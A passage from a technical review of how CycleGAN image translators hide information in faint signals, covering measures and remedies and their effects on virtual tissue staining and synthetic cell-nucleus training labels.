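| CycleGAN with both | 6.1 | 151 | 0.236 | −0.45 | 238 | 0.25 |
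| UNIT | 6.4 | 362 | 0.075 | 19.6 | 528 | 0.212 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 | 245 | 0.126 | 21.4 | 687 | 0.153 |
| pix2pix (supervised) | – | – | 0.404 | – | – | 0.301 |

On the game frames, noise cut CycleGAN's honesty gap by two thirds and its sensitivity by nearly four fifths. The guess loss cut the gap by somewhat less and the sensitivity by about half. The reconstructed frames are consistent with these measurements. After training with noise, G placed the road markings where it would also place them from the correct label map, rather than where they were in the original frame, so it was filling in a typical road. With the guess loss, road markings still tended to return to their original places, which suggests that F continued to pass on some hidden information.

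The CycleGAN with the guess loss labelled the white part of a white and green truck as building and the green part as vegetation. The training images contained no truck in these colours. The labels were as wrong as they had been for the car, but this time the reconstruction was a rough approximation, and a person could see from the map roughly what G had to work with. Bashkirova and colleagues take such cases as a clue to what is missing from the training data.

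Translation quality improved much less than the honesty gap did. Noise raised accuracy on the game frames from 0.226 to 0.240, which closes about 8% of the distance to the supervised model. If hiding had been the main cause of the wrong labels, removing most of it should have helped more. More likely, the remedies removed a shortcut but gave F no information about which labels are correct.

Bashkirova and colleagues scored the opposite direction, from labels to frames, indirectly, because a label map has many correct frames and comparing the generated frame with the one real frame would be unfair. They used pix2pix to turn the generated frame back into labels, then compared these with the labels pix2pix produced from the real frame. The score was the area on which the two label maps agree divided by the area that either one covers. Plain CycleGAN scored 0.203, compared with 0.208 with the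 guess loss alone, 0.230 with noise, and 0.24 with both remedies.

The published paper claims that the combination beats both single remedies on translation quality and honesty. The table supports the claim for honesty, but for translation quality the result depends on the score. Accuracy on the game frames was slightly lower with both remedies than with either one alone.

The Google Maps results are harder to interpret. The combination brought the honesty gap to −0.45, which is indistinguishable from zero given a reported spread of 2.3. But sensitivity was 238, about 5% below that of plain CycleGAN, whereas noise alone reduced it by 12%. If both measures tracked the same hidden signal, closing the honesty gap should have lowered sensitivity by more than 5%. G may react strongly to grain on a street map for reasons unrelated to hiding, a possibility the 2017 experiments also left open, or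 F may still have passed on information that survives rounding. The paper has no test that would distinguish between these explanations.

### Low scores from poor translators

UNIT and MUNIT have among the smallest honesty gaps on the game frames, at 6.4 and 2.5, but they are the two worst translators in the table. UNIT's accuracy is 0.075, a third of CycleGAN's. Choosing a network by its honesty gap alone would therefore favor poor translators.

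Part of the problem is that H is a difference between two errors. If a system's ordinary reconstruction is already poor, its error rises little when rounding removes the fine texture, so it gets a low score whether or not it was using the texture. Another possibility is that the information survives rounding. F could use the legal colours as a code, for instance by marking red cars as "building" and blue ones as "tree". The label map would be visibly and badly wrong, but the honesty gap would not detect the code. Bashkirova and colleagues describe the reconstructions of all three systems as almost perfect regardless of translation quality, which fits this second possibility better. On Google Maps, both systems have gaps close to CycleGAN's, so their low scores on the game frames do not reflect a general resistance to hiding information.

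The gap can also overstate the hidden information. Suppose F blurs the boundary between a road and a pavement, or paints an uncertain region in a blend of grey and green. Rounding turns the blur into a jagged edge and the blend into speckles. G may then draw the region badly, even though the blur and the blend were visible and hid nothing. Street maps are probably more prone to this error than label maps, because the edges of their roads and letters contain intermediate colours. The reported gap also varies widely between images; for CycleGAN with noise on the game frames, it was 9.2 ± 7.4.

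A reviewer of the paper by Bashkirova and colleagues called the measures "quite ad-hoc" but reasonable, and pointed out that training with noise should directly improve a score for sensitivity to noise. The honesty gap is therefore more independent evidence for the noise remedy. Another reviewer complained that both remedies already existed in the literature in some form, and the conference's summary of the reviews called them "heuristic". The case for the remedies therefore depends on how well they worked, though neither remark counts against the measurements.

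### Different weights for the defended models

Differences in the weight λ on the cycle-consistency loss also weaken the comparison, though they are apparent only from the supplement to Bashkirova and colleagues. Plain CycleGAN used a weight of 10 in both directions. On the game frames, the version with noise used 5 and 3, and the version with the guess loss used 1.5 and 1. A lower weight reduces the incentive to reconstruct the input perfectly, and therefore to hide information, even without noise or a new discriminator.

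The researchers tried plain CycleGAN with smaller weights, such as 5 and 3, and report that the translation became unreliable. That justifies using 10 for the best plain model, but it doesn't show how much of the fall from 27.4 to 9.2 was due to the noise. An honesty score for the plain model with the smaller weights would have shown this, but the paper does not include one.

The other datasets give a fairer test of the noise. On Google Maps, the models with and without noise both used weights of 10, and the honesty gap still fell from 21.8 to 12.3. So noise reduced the gap on its own, though by 44% rather than the 67% on the game frames. No dataset gives an equally fair test of the guess loss. Its weights on Google Maps were 1 and 2, so part of its large improvement there could come from putting less weight on reconstruction. This matters for the claim that the guess discriminator detects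 hidden signals, but hardly matters to someone who only wants a better translator, since the change in weights is part of the method.

Noise is therefore better supported than the guess loss, even though the guess loss has the lower honesty gap on Google Maps. Neither removes the mismatch between the two domains. *StegoGAN* (2024), which presents a later method for domains that do not fully correspond, notes that methods for making translation robust to small perturbations still assume that each class in one domain has a counterpart in the other.

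### Actors that correspond one to one

In every case so far, F had to discard detail that G later needed. The third dataset was meant to avoid this. It contains computer-rendered human figures performing 20 kinds of action. Bashkirova and colleagues translated images of one figure into images of another, with the same background, lighting and viewpoint in both domains. They used 1,561 training images and 357 test images for each figure.

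The mapping is one-to-one. Each domain has a single actor, so G can store that actor's appearance in its weights. Only the pose varies from image to image, and the other actor can show it just as well. The argument about red and grey roofs therefore does not apply here. F can translate faithfully and still allow a perfect reconstruction, so the cycle-consistency loss favors neither a hidden signal nor a faithful translation.

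CycleGAN's sensitivity to noise was nevertheless 6.5, compared with 1.1 after training with noise and 2.4 with the guess loss. The translation's mean squared error against the correct image of the other actor fell from 32.5 to 22.2 with noise and to 23.6 with the guess loss. Bashkirova and colleagues were surprised by this result and concluded that the self-adversarial attack also occurs in one-to-one translation.

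If they are right, lost detail cannot be the whole explanation, though it is still the usual one. *Quality Metric Guided Portrait Line Drawing Generation from Unpaired Training Data* (2022) attributes the invisible signals that CycleGAN spreads through its portraits to the imbalance of information between photographs and line drawings. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the aerial maps, that a complex photograph is compressed into a simple map. Both accounts are plausible for their own cases. The example of the actors suggests that a many-to-one mapping makes hiding necessary for a low loss, but that hiding can also arise where a low loss doesn't require it.

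There are reasons to expect this. Nothing in the training specifies that the two actors correspond or which of their poses match. In later work on translation with many possible answers, *Evaluation of Correctness in Unsupervised Many-to-Many Image Translation*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2021) found that none of the systems they tested could reliably infer from the data which features the domains share. They also noted that when the input does not determine some feature of the output, such as whether a face has a beard, a one-to-one model might base that feature on an unrelated property, like the brightness of the top-left pixel. A generator that can use such a cue can also use a faint texture.

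The order in which generators learn may also contribute. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) shows a zebra-to-horse network that did little more than copy its input after 3 epochs and had learned to change the colours by epoch 10. A near-copy contains almost everything needed for reconstruction, so G could begin by relying on traces of the source. As the discriminator penalizes visible traces, F might weaken them without removing them, and G might learn to reconstruct the source from the fainter traces. This conjecture would explain a hidden signal even between two actors whose images contain equal amounts of detail.

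However, the evidence for the signal is weaker for the images of actors than for the other datasets. These images have no short list of legal colours, so there is no honesty gap, and the conclusion rests on sensitivity to noise alone. That sensitivity is also modest. The score is an area over a range of 0.2, so dividing it by 0.2 gives the average mean squared error. (This is the preprint's definition. The published version gives a norm instead but reports the same scores.) For the game frames, 447 becomes 2,235, whose square root is about 47 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, the only scale on which a score that large is possible. For the actors, 6.5 becomes 32.5, or just under 6 levels. The added noise, averaged in the same way, is about 15 levels. G therefore magnified the noise about threefold on the game frames, but on the actors its output changed less than its input did.

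The actor occupies only part of the image, and the unchanging background contributes almost nothing to the average, so an average over the whole image could hide a strong effect on the actor. The drop from 6.5 to 1.1 is still real, and the models with and without noise had the same loss weights. But training with noise makes any network less sensitive to noise, and the translations could be better because noise generally reduces overfitting.

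The matched images would allow a more direct test. G could reconstruct the first actor once from F's translation and once from the correct image of the second actor in the same pose. If the reconstruction from F's translation were consistently closer to the original, even though the translation contained visible mistakes, G would have to be using something in the translation other than the pose.

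## Hidden signals about cell markers in stained kidney tissue

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue because most cells are nearly transparent under a microscope. Each stain colours particular substances, so a single stained slice shows only part of what a pathologist may need. Virtual staining uses image translation to show how the tissue would look with a different stain. The details this translation loses often concern specific kinds of cell, which makes it easier to investigate what information a hidden signal carries.

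### What the stains show

*Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings* (Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2021) uses three stains of kidney tissue. Periodic acid-Schiff (PAS), a routine stain, colours proteins with sugars attached throughout the tissue and gives a general view of the kidney's structure. CD68 adds a brown mark to a protein produced only by macrophages, which are immune cells that engulf debris. CD34 adds a red mark to the cells that line blood vessels. All three preparations also contain a dye that shows cell nuclei.

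PAS colours some parts of macrophages, but not the parts that CD68 marks, and it colours much else. A PAS image therefore doesn't establish where the macrophages are. It gives a better clue to where the blood vessels are, because it colours a thin layer just beneath their lining.

Translating from CD68 to PAS removes the brown markers and adds sugar-rich structures that CD68 does not show, and translating from PAS to CD68 does the reverse. Both directions discard some information and invent some, so training encourages both generators to hide information, whereas with aerial photographs and street maps it encouraged only one to do so.

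If a generator that turns PAS images into CD68 images left out macrophages altogether, any single result would still be a valid CD68 image, but the discriminator would soon learn that generated images never contain macrophages. Training therefore pushes the generator to put some in plausible places. The cycle-consistency loss is stricter because it requires the macrophages in a real CD68 image to reappear in their original positions after the image is translated to PAS and back, even though the PAS image should not show them clearly.

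### Noise that moves the macrophages

In this experiment, X is the set of CD68 images and Y is the set of PAS images, so F removes the macrophage markers and G must restore them. A second pair of generators does the same for CD34. The tissue came from 10 patients who had a kidney removed because of cancer, and the researchers took samples as far from the tumour as possible. They trained CycleGAN on 5,000 random patches of 508 × 508 pixels from four of the patients.

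They then added Gaussian noise to the intermediate PAS image F(x) and passed the result to G. The noise had a standard deviation σ between 0.05 and 0.9 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, or roughly 6 to 115 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Moderate noise left the tissue structure unchanged but moved the macrophages or vessel markers to different, plausible places. Two noise samples with the same σ gave different arrangements, and stronger noise gave more variety. CD68 images still looked realistic at a σ of 0.3, but CD34 images were visibly noisy at that level and looked realistic only up to about 0.1.

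This experiment shows what kind of content the noise destroys, which the experiments on street maps had not. The noise disturbs the exact positions of the macrophages, which are not plainly visible in the PAS image. The outlines of the tissue survive, and G can rebuild those from features that are plainly visible. Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues infer that the faint signal in F(x) encodes the stain-specific markers.

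The inference is reasonable, but the paper doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. G has to put macrophages somewhere even when it receives a real PAS image, which contains no signal from F. If it has learned to base their positions partly on fine grain, adding noise to a real PAS image would move them too. The paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't report how many macrophages return to their original positions without noise, and G could place a few correctly from visible evidence because PAS colours parts of some macrophages. A more direct test, adapted from Chu and colleagues' experiment with trees, would be to remove one macrophage from x and check whether it also vanishes from the reconstruction while the PAS image in between looks the same.

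Nor does the experiment show that the rearranged markers correspond to anything in the tissue. The researchers call this an open question.

In her doctoral thesis, *Generative Adversarial Networks in Digital Histopathology*, Vasiljević (2022) ran the cycle the other way, from PAS to another stain and back. The same amount of noise (a σ of 0.5, about 64 levels if the scale was again −1 to 1) damaged the reconstructed PAS image more when the intermediate stain was CD68 than when it was Sirius Red, which shows structures such as collagen fibres. She hypothesises that harder translations need more hidden information. StarGAN, which uses one generator for all five stains in the study, seemed even more sensitive to the noise. Both observations come from example images rather than measurements, so they only suggest a pattern.

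### Rearranged markers as training data

Disturbing the signal, whatever it encodes, produces many versions of the same tissue with the markers in different places. Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues used these versions to train a separate U-Net network to outline glomeruli, the small clusters of vessels in which the kidney filters blood. Glomeruli are visible in every stain, and CycleGAN doesn't change their shape or position, so an expert's outline drawn on the original image still fits the altered one.

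During training, each CD68 image had a 50% chance of going through the round trip. F turned it into a PAS image, the program added noise with a random σ up to a limit, and G turned it back. According to the paper, the best limit was 0.05, about 6 levels, for both stains, but the thesis gives 0.01 for CD34.

The table compares training with and without the altered images, for the full training set and for a tenth of it. Precision is the share of the area marked as glomerulus that is glomerulus, recall is the share of the true glomerulus area that the network marks, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

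| Stain and number of glomeruli | F1 without | F1 with | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD68, 53 | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.754 | 0.832 | 0.728 | 0.713 |
| CD68, 529 | 0.853 | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| CD34, 57 | 0.837 | 0.839 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.919 | 0.913 |
| CD34, 568 | 0.888 | 0.903 | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.931 | 0.919 |

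The gain comes entirely from precision. Scarred glomeruli tend to attract macrophages, so a network trained on few patients may learn to treat brown markers as a sign of a glomerulus and label areas where there is none. Moving the markers breaks that association but does not teach the network new glomerulus shapes, so recall stays flat or falls slightly.

These improvements are modest. With all the data, they are about the size of the standard deviation of the F1 scores without the altered images, which was 0.018 for CD68 and 0.015 for CD34. The comparison also lacks a version that sends images through the round trip without noise, and the round trip alone changes an image somewhat. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the hidden signal, but they do support the method as a way to vary training images, and CycleGAN needs no extra annotation.

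In her thesis, Vasiljević also applied the trained U-Nets to PAS images that a different CycleGAN had turned into CD68 images. Training with rearranged markers raised F1 by 24.1% on average for these images, and by 6.4% in the equivalent test for CD34. On images from one early stage of the CD68 CycleGAN's training, the ordinary U-Nets failed to recognise glomeruli at all. She attributes the difference to noise that CycleGAN encodes in its translations.

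### A density model for translated images

If a translated image contains a faint texture that real images lack, a program with a good statistical description of real images might detect it even though a person can't. Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues tried this in *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (2022), using tissue from a similar group of 10 patients.

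They started from a practical problem. A U-Net trained to outline glomeruli in PAS images scored an F1 of 0.907 on real PAS images and almost zero on other stains. Translating the other stains to PAS first helped a great deal, but the scores still fell short of 0.907:

| Original stain | F1 without translation | F1 after translation to PAS |
|---|---|---|
| Jones H&E | 0.084 | 0.849 |
| Sirius Red | 0.016 | 0.870 |
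| CD34 | 0.070 | 0.754 |
| CD68 | 0.001 | 0.683 |

The translations looked very realistic. Nisar and colleagues suspected that imperceptible noise from CycleGAN was confusing the U-Net, and they knew of earlier work that had detected adversarial examples with a PixelCNN. This is a density model, a network that estimates how probable an image is. It goes through the pixels in order and predicts each one from those before it, so the probability of an image y with n pixels is

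$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Because the model multiplies so many terms, very small irregularities add up. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a faint texture made each value just 1% less probable, the whole patch would become about $e^{31}$ times less probable. (This example is not from the paper.)

Available memory limited patches to 32 by 32 pixels, so the researchers cut 5,000 larger images into 1,280,000 patches. Training one PixelCNN on real PAS images took about 15 days on four graphics processors.

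To compare two sets of images, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the model's scores. For sets of equal size, this is the average gap between scores of the same rank. The distance between the real PAS images used for training and those kept for testing was 0.088. For the four translated stains, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.58, roughly five to seven times as much. Translations with a larger distance tended to have a lower F1 (correlation −0.73).

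The model clearly picks up a difference that people overlook, but it would react similarly to a slightly different palette, a little blur, or the faint repeating patterns that generators often leave. The distance measures any departure from typical PAS images. It doesn't show whether G uses that departure to reconstruct the original. Nisar and colleagues present hidden noise as a hypothesis and say that their method detects any kind of domain shift, meaning any difference between a network's training images and those it later receives. Measuring the distance again for a translator trained without the cycle-consistency loss would have helped separate these explanations.

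A small distance would not rule out a hidden signal either. The test compares probabilities, and a code that resembled the natural grain of PAS images could leave those probabilities unchanged.

The correlation also needs care, because it rests on only four stains, with three CycleGAN models for each, and a correlation of −0.73 leaves almost half of the variation in F1 unexplained. The same paper also reports a second measure, which compares the U-Net's internal features on real and translated images. This measure followed the F1 scores more closely and gave CD68, the stain with the lowest F1, by far the largest shift (0.248, compared with 0.097 to 0.138 for the others). Because it is built from the segmentation network, it picks out the differences that matter for segmentation, whereas a PixelCNN takes all differences into account.

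### Convincing images with very different scores

Most researchers judge virtual stains at least partly by eye. *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer* (Vasiljević, Nisar and colleagues, 2022) tested how far that judgement can be trusted by changing CycleGAN's normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal values. The resulting stains still looked convincing, but a segmentation network worked much better on some than on others.

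In Vasiljević's thesis, the U-Net reached an average F1 of 0.684 when CycleGAN turned CD68 images into PAS images with its standard normalisation, but 0.167 with layer normalisation, another common type. Repeating the same training could also change the outcome. Two CycleGAN models with identical designs, trained separately to turn PAS into Sirius Red, gave average scores of 0.776 and 0.034, although the images from both looked plausible.

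Vasiljević uses "plausible" to mean that an isolated image looks right to a trained expert who has no neighbouring slices and no information about the patient. People usually check such images in roughly this way, and they miss errors of this kind because, in an isolated image, a macrophage in the wrong place looks exactly like one in the right place.

She also applied a density model to the translations and found that every version of CycleGAN produced images distributed differently from real ones. But she warns that the size of the difference does not necessarily match the performance of a segmentation network, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the correlation of −0.73. She applied two standard measures of image similarity, PSNR and SSIM, to the reconstructions, but neither ranked the versions of CycleGAN by how useful their translations were.

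A high segmentation score doesn't show that cell markers are in the right place, since a U-Net can outline every glomerulus correctly in an image whose macrophages are all misplaced. Vasiljević, Nisar and colleagues therefore warn against relying on either visual inspection or the scores of pretrained networks. The thesis, with advice from a pathologist, separates tasks by what they require. It accepts counting glomeruli in a translated image, but not measuring the density of small vessels in a CD34 image made from PAS, because CD34 strongly marks capillaries that PAS may not show at all.

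### Checking virtual stains since 2024

Virtual staining still relies heavily on CycleGAN training, which produces hidden signals. *From Pixels to Pathology* (2025) notes that most methods for transferring stains without matched images build on CycleGAN, and that it is hard to keep the anatomy consistent without matched pixels. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026) calls CycleGAN the most common choice for adapting images from one domain to another.

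Recent work on safety concentrates on hallucinations, features in a virtual stain that a real stain of the same tissue would not show. *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AQuA, a system that checks for them by translating images back and forth. One network translates the faint glow of unstained tissue under certain light into haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the most widely used stain, and another translates it back. AQuA repeats this cycle several times so that errors accumulate, and a classifier then accepts or rejects the image. It was 99.8% accurate on about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% on about 2,400 lung images. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in 2025 as *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining and digital pathology*.

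In a comparison on 127 kidney images, AQuA rejected all 61 that came from poorly trained networks. Three pathologists, who like AQuA had no real stain for reference, accepted some of these, including images that were missing several cell nuclei.

A round-trip test can mislead, as the mislabelled car from the video game showed. AQuA is less vulnerable to this than a simple check of reconstruction error, because the researchers trained its staining network on matched images and a separate classifier examines the whole sequence of translations. But they did not design AQuA to find hidden signals, and its accuracy figures do not show whether it would.

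*Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different weakness in AQuA's tests. The tests counted images as bad if they came from a network whose training had stopped early, but well-trained networks also hallucinate. Oh and colleagues define a hallucination by comparing the virtual stain with the real one, and they count only two earlier studies that tried to detect such errors, including AQuA.

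Oh and colleagues also conclude that an image unlike the training data may be accurate and that a hallucination may resemble that data. A density model such as a PixelCNN could therefore miss an invented macrophage that looked like a real one.

Their own detector examines the internal features of the translating network. It stores the features of images whose virtual stains matched the real ones well, and flags a new image as risky if its features are far from the stored ones. They found that the networks with the fewest hallucinations were not always the ones whose hallucinations were easiest to detect. A hospital choosing a virtual staining system would therefore need to test both how often it hallucinates and how easily those hallucinations can be detected.

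The detector also depends on how one measures a match. By default, Oh and colleagues use PSNR, a form of SSIM, and a measure based on a neural network's features. In *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining*, Teixeira, Klöckner and colleagues (2025) argue that PSNR and SSIM are not robust enough to judge virtual stains.

The most dependable check is still a real stain of the same tissue. *Deep learning-enabled virtual multiplexed immunostaining of label-free tissue for vascular invasion assessment* (2025) describes a network that produces several virtual stains, including one for ERG, which marks the lining of blood vessels, as CD34 does. The researchers photographed unstained tissue, then stained it chemically and compared the virtual and chemical stains. They reported good agreement on 30 tissue samples not used to train the network. Such a comparison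 can reveal a misplaced marker, whether or not a hidden signal caused it. Comparing two chemical stains this way is harder, because removing the first can damage the tissue and a neighbouring slice does not contain exactly the same cells. The check also requires the chemical staining that virtual staining is meant to replace, so a laboratory can use it to validate a system but not to check every patient's images.

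## Wrong training labels in images of cell nuclei

A hidden signal can also harm a network that is not involved in the translation. Programs that outline cell nuclei in microscope images learn from examples in which an expert has drawn around every nucleus. Drawing these outlines is slow and experts often disagree, especially in fluorescence microscopy, where nuclei glow against a dark background and tend to cluster. CycleGAN can instead start from an invented mask, a black-and-white drawing of where the nuclei should be, and generate a matching microscope image. The mask then serves as the label, so nobody has to draw one by hand.

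In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues built training sets in this way and found that hidden signals can make the labels wrong. X is now the set of masks and Y is the set of microscope images, so F turns a mask into an image and G turns the image back into a mask.

### One visible nucleus

In their most severe example, F received a crowded mask and produced an image with a single visible nucleus. G still returned an almost perfect copy of the mask. When the researchers stretched the local contrast, as Chu and colleagues had done with street maps, they found faint texture in the regions that had looked empty.

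A mask of this kind can be described in few bits. Five numbers define an ellipse: two for its centre and one each for its length, elongation and angle. At 8 bits per number, 150 ellipses, the most in any of the masks, need 6,000 bits. A single-channel image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 65,536 bits at one bit per pixel, more than ten times as much.

Here the mask is hidden in the richer microscope image, whereas the aerial photograph was hidden in the simpler street map. Unlike a street map, which cannot show the colour of a roof, a microscope image can show every nucleus in a mask. F could draw them all and G could trace them, which would give a low reconstruction error with no hidden signal. A hidden signal was also unnecessary for the two computer-rendered actors that Bashkirova and colleagues studied, where the evidence for one was sensitivity to noise. The evidence is plainer here, because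 comparing the image with the reconstructed mask shows which nuclei are missing from the image.

Utz and colleagues attribute the omissions to the discriminator, which tests whether an image looks like a real microscope image. An image with a few nuclei missing still looks real, so leaving them out adds very little to F's loss.

That explains why leaving out nuclei adds little to the loss, but drawing them all would also add little, so something else must favour leaving them out. The synthetic masks could be the reason. The researchers chose the number and size of the ellipses by looking at three images from each dataset, and they cite Böhland and colleagues, who found that CycleGAN gives satisfactory results only if the synthetic masks resemble real nuclei in shape and number. If the masks are more crowded than real images, D_Y can learn to rate crowded images as more likely to be fake.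 F can then lower both losses by drawing fewer nuclei and encoding the rest faintly. The paper doesn't test this idea by varying the number of ellipses.

### Which mask becomes the label

To make a mask, the program draws ellipses with a random position, size and angle. The eccentricity e, which measures how elongated an ellipse is, lies between 0.4 and 0.9. If a is half the ellipse's length, half its width is

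$$b = a\sqrt{1 - e^2}$$

An ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.4 is nearly round, and one with 0.9 is less than half as wide as it is long. The ellipses may touch but not overlap. The researchers generated new random masks throughout CycleGAN's training, then used F to turn a fixed set of 1,500 masks into images. They trained StarDist, a widely used network for outlining nuclei, on these images and their labels, and tested it on real microscope images labeled by experts.

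The label for a generated image could be either the original mask x or the reconstructed mask G(F(x)). If x contains 30 nuclei and F draws only 20 of them, x would be wrong about the missing ten. If G uses only what is visible in the image, it returns a mask with 20 nuclei, which is correct for this image. Utz and colleagues chose the reconstructed mask for this reason and because real nuclei are not exact ellipses, so a mask traced from the image can follow shapes that the original mask lacks.

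The choice fails if F has hidden the other ten nuclei in the image, because G then restores them and the label again marks ten patches of empty background as nuclei. A low reconstruction error is a bad sign in this case, since G can match the original mask only by repeating the mask's mistakes about the image.

A remedy therefore has to stop G from marking nuclei that F left out; it doesn't have to make F draw every nucleus. With the researchers' remedy, the generated images still differed from the original masks, but the reconstructed masks matched those images.

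### A filter and a denoiser

Utz and colleagues compared three remedies, each of which alters the image on its way from F to G. If R stands for the alteration, the cycle-consistency loss for this direction becomes

$$L_{cyc}^{R} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(R(F(x))) - x\|_1$$

The discriminator still receives the unaltered image F(x). The paper gives one pair of weights for the cycle-consistency loss (10 for the generator that makes microscope images and 15 for the one that makes masks), so the comparison apparently avoids the differences in weights that complicated the results of Bashkirova and colleagues.

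The researchers' own remedy is a frequency filter. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of cosine waves. For an image with N by M pixels, where $y_{ab}$ is the brightness at position (a, b), the coefficient for each wave is

$$C_{ij} = \alpha_i \alpha_j \sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{M-1} y_{ab}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2a+1)i}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2b+1)j}{2M}$$

The numbers i and j set how rapidly the wave varies in each direction, and the α's are scaling factors. When i and j are both zero, the coefficient gives the overall brightness of the image. The filter sets the coefficients for the highest 50% of frequencies to zero and converts the rest back into an image that looks almost the same as the original. The filter also removes some real detail, such as small bright spots inside nuclei, though the researchers argue that G doesn't need these spots to draw a mask.

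The removed coefficients cannot affect G's output, so by the chain rule the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to them is zero, and storing information in them does not reduce that error. F can still use those frequencies to make the nuclei look realistic to D_Y.

The denoiser came from *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019). Porav and colleagues were translating driving scenes from day to night to create training images for a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They put a denoising network between the two generators to remove the faint high-frequency signal. They report that the resulting images worked better as training data than those from a standard CycleGAN or from two other translation systems, MUNIT and DRIT.

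For the nuclei, Utz and colleagues used the denoiser DnCNN, which its developers had trained to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 55, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Its weights stayed frozen while CycleGAN trained. If it had kept learning from the reconstruction error, it would have learned to let the signal through. But even a frozen denoiser passes gradients back to F, so F can learn which faint patterns survive it. The denoiser's effect also depends on the image, unlike that of the filter, which always removes the same frequencies.

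### Rounding the class scores in street scenes

The remaining remedy is to add noise. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, added a reconstruction task to try to improve a segmentation network. Their F assigns classes such as "road" and "traffic sign" to the pixels of a photograph, and G rebuilds the photograph from F's output. But F passed on the photograph's details in a hidden signal, which made reconstruction too easy to improve F's segmentation much.

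Löhdefink and Fingscheidt used 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, reduced to 512 by 256 pixels. Unlike in an ordinary CycleGAN, F also trained on the correct label for every pixel. F outputs 20 scores per pixel, one for each class. Before G received these scores, they added Gaussian noise at one of nine strengths, rounded each score to a few evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 (four values for two-bit rounding), or set every score except the highest to zero.

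The table gives the mean intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes. For each class, IoU is the area where the predicted and correct labels agree divided by the area that either one covers. PSNR measures the accuracy of the reconstructed photograph in decibels. Higher values are better for both metrics.

| Training | Mean IoU (%) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network alone | 40.2 | – |
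| CycleGAN without noise | 39.4 | 25.37 |
| CycleGAN, highest score only | 41.4 | 24.71 |
| CycleGAN, best Gaussian noise | 42.1 | 24.96 |
| CycleGAN, four-bit rounding | 43.3 | 25.54 |
| CycleGAN, two-bit rounding | 45.1 | 25.30 |
| CycleGAN, one-bit rounding | 7.7 | 24.38 |

Without noise, the second task slightly worsened the segmentation. Two-bit rounding raised the IoU by 5.7 points over the same CycleGAN without it, largely because F began to recognise traffic signs, trucks, buses and trains, which the segmentation network on its own never predicted. A few such classes can change the average considerably, since raising one of 20 classes from 0 to 40% adds two points.

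The results with Gaussian noise show no clear pattern. The best result, 42.1%, came from fairly weak noise, but noise with ten times the power of the scores gave 41.9%, and two of the three strengths in between gave less than 40%. The paper reports one value per setting and no measure of spread, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt infer from the better segmentation that rounding stopped the hidden signal. But the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as before, which could mean either that G had learned to rebuild photographs from the visible labels or that F was still passing it hidden details. Rounding may have made a code harder to learn, but it left enough capacity for one. With 131,072 pixels, 20 scores per pixel and two bits per score, F's output can hold 640 KiB, while the uncompressed photograph takes up 384 KiB. (This calculation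 is not in the paper.) Most of the scores at each pixel are for classes other than the highest-scoring one, so F can change them without changing the label.

### Results on real nuclei

Utz and colleagues tested the three remedies on two public collections of fluorescence images. The more varied one, from the 2018 Data Science Bowl competition, includes nuclei from humans, mice and flies in many different states and has a test set of 53 images. For the noise remedy, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the generated microscope images but don't report how strong it was.

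A predicted nucleus counts as correct if its IoU with a real one reaches a threshold. If a prediction covers 250 of a real nucleus's 400 pixels and nothing else, its IoU is 0.625, so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. Precision is now the percentage of predicted nuclei that are correct, and recall is the percentage of real nuclei that StarDist finds. Each value is the average of three runs and is reported with the spread between them.

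| Source of training images | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Precision at 0.75 | Recall at 0.75 | F1 at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 74.3 ± 5 | 63.7 ± 3 | 68.6 ± 4 | 49.9 ± 5 | 40.2 ± 3 | 43.3 ± 4 |
| With frequency filter | 94.0 ± 1 | 61.1 ± 1 | 74.0 ± 1 | 85.6 ± 1 | 55.6 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 |
| With denoiser | 92.3 ± 1 | 62.8 ± 3 | 74.7 ± 2 | 77.3 ± 11 | 52.4 ± 5 | 62.4 ± 7 |
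| With noise | 87.0 ± 14 | 39.8 ± 31 | 50.3 ± 37 | 67.7 ± 32 | 35.5 ± 29 | 44.5 ± 36 |

When StarDist was trained on plain CycleGAN's images, about a quarter of the nuclei it found at the looser threshold were wrong. The filter reduced this to 6%, while recall fell slightly. One would expect this pattern from correcting labels that mark nuclei on empty background, since such labels train a network to find nuclei that aren't there.

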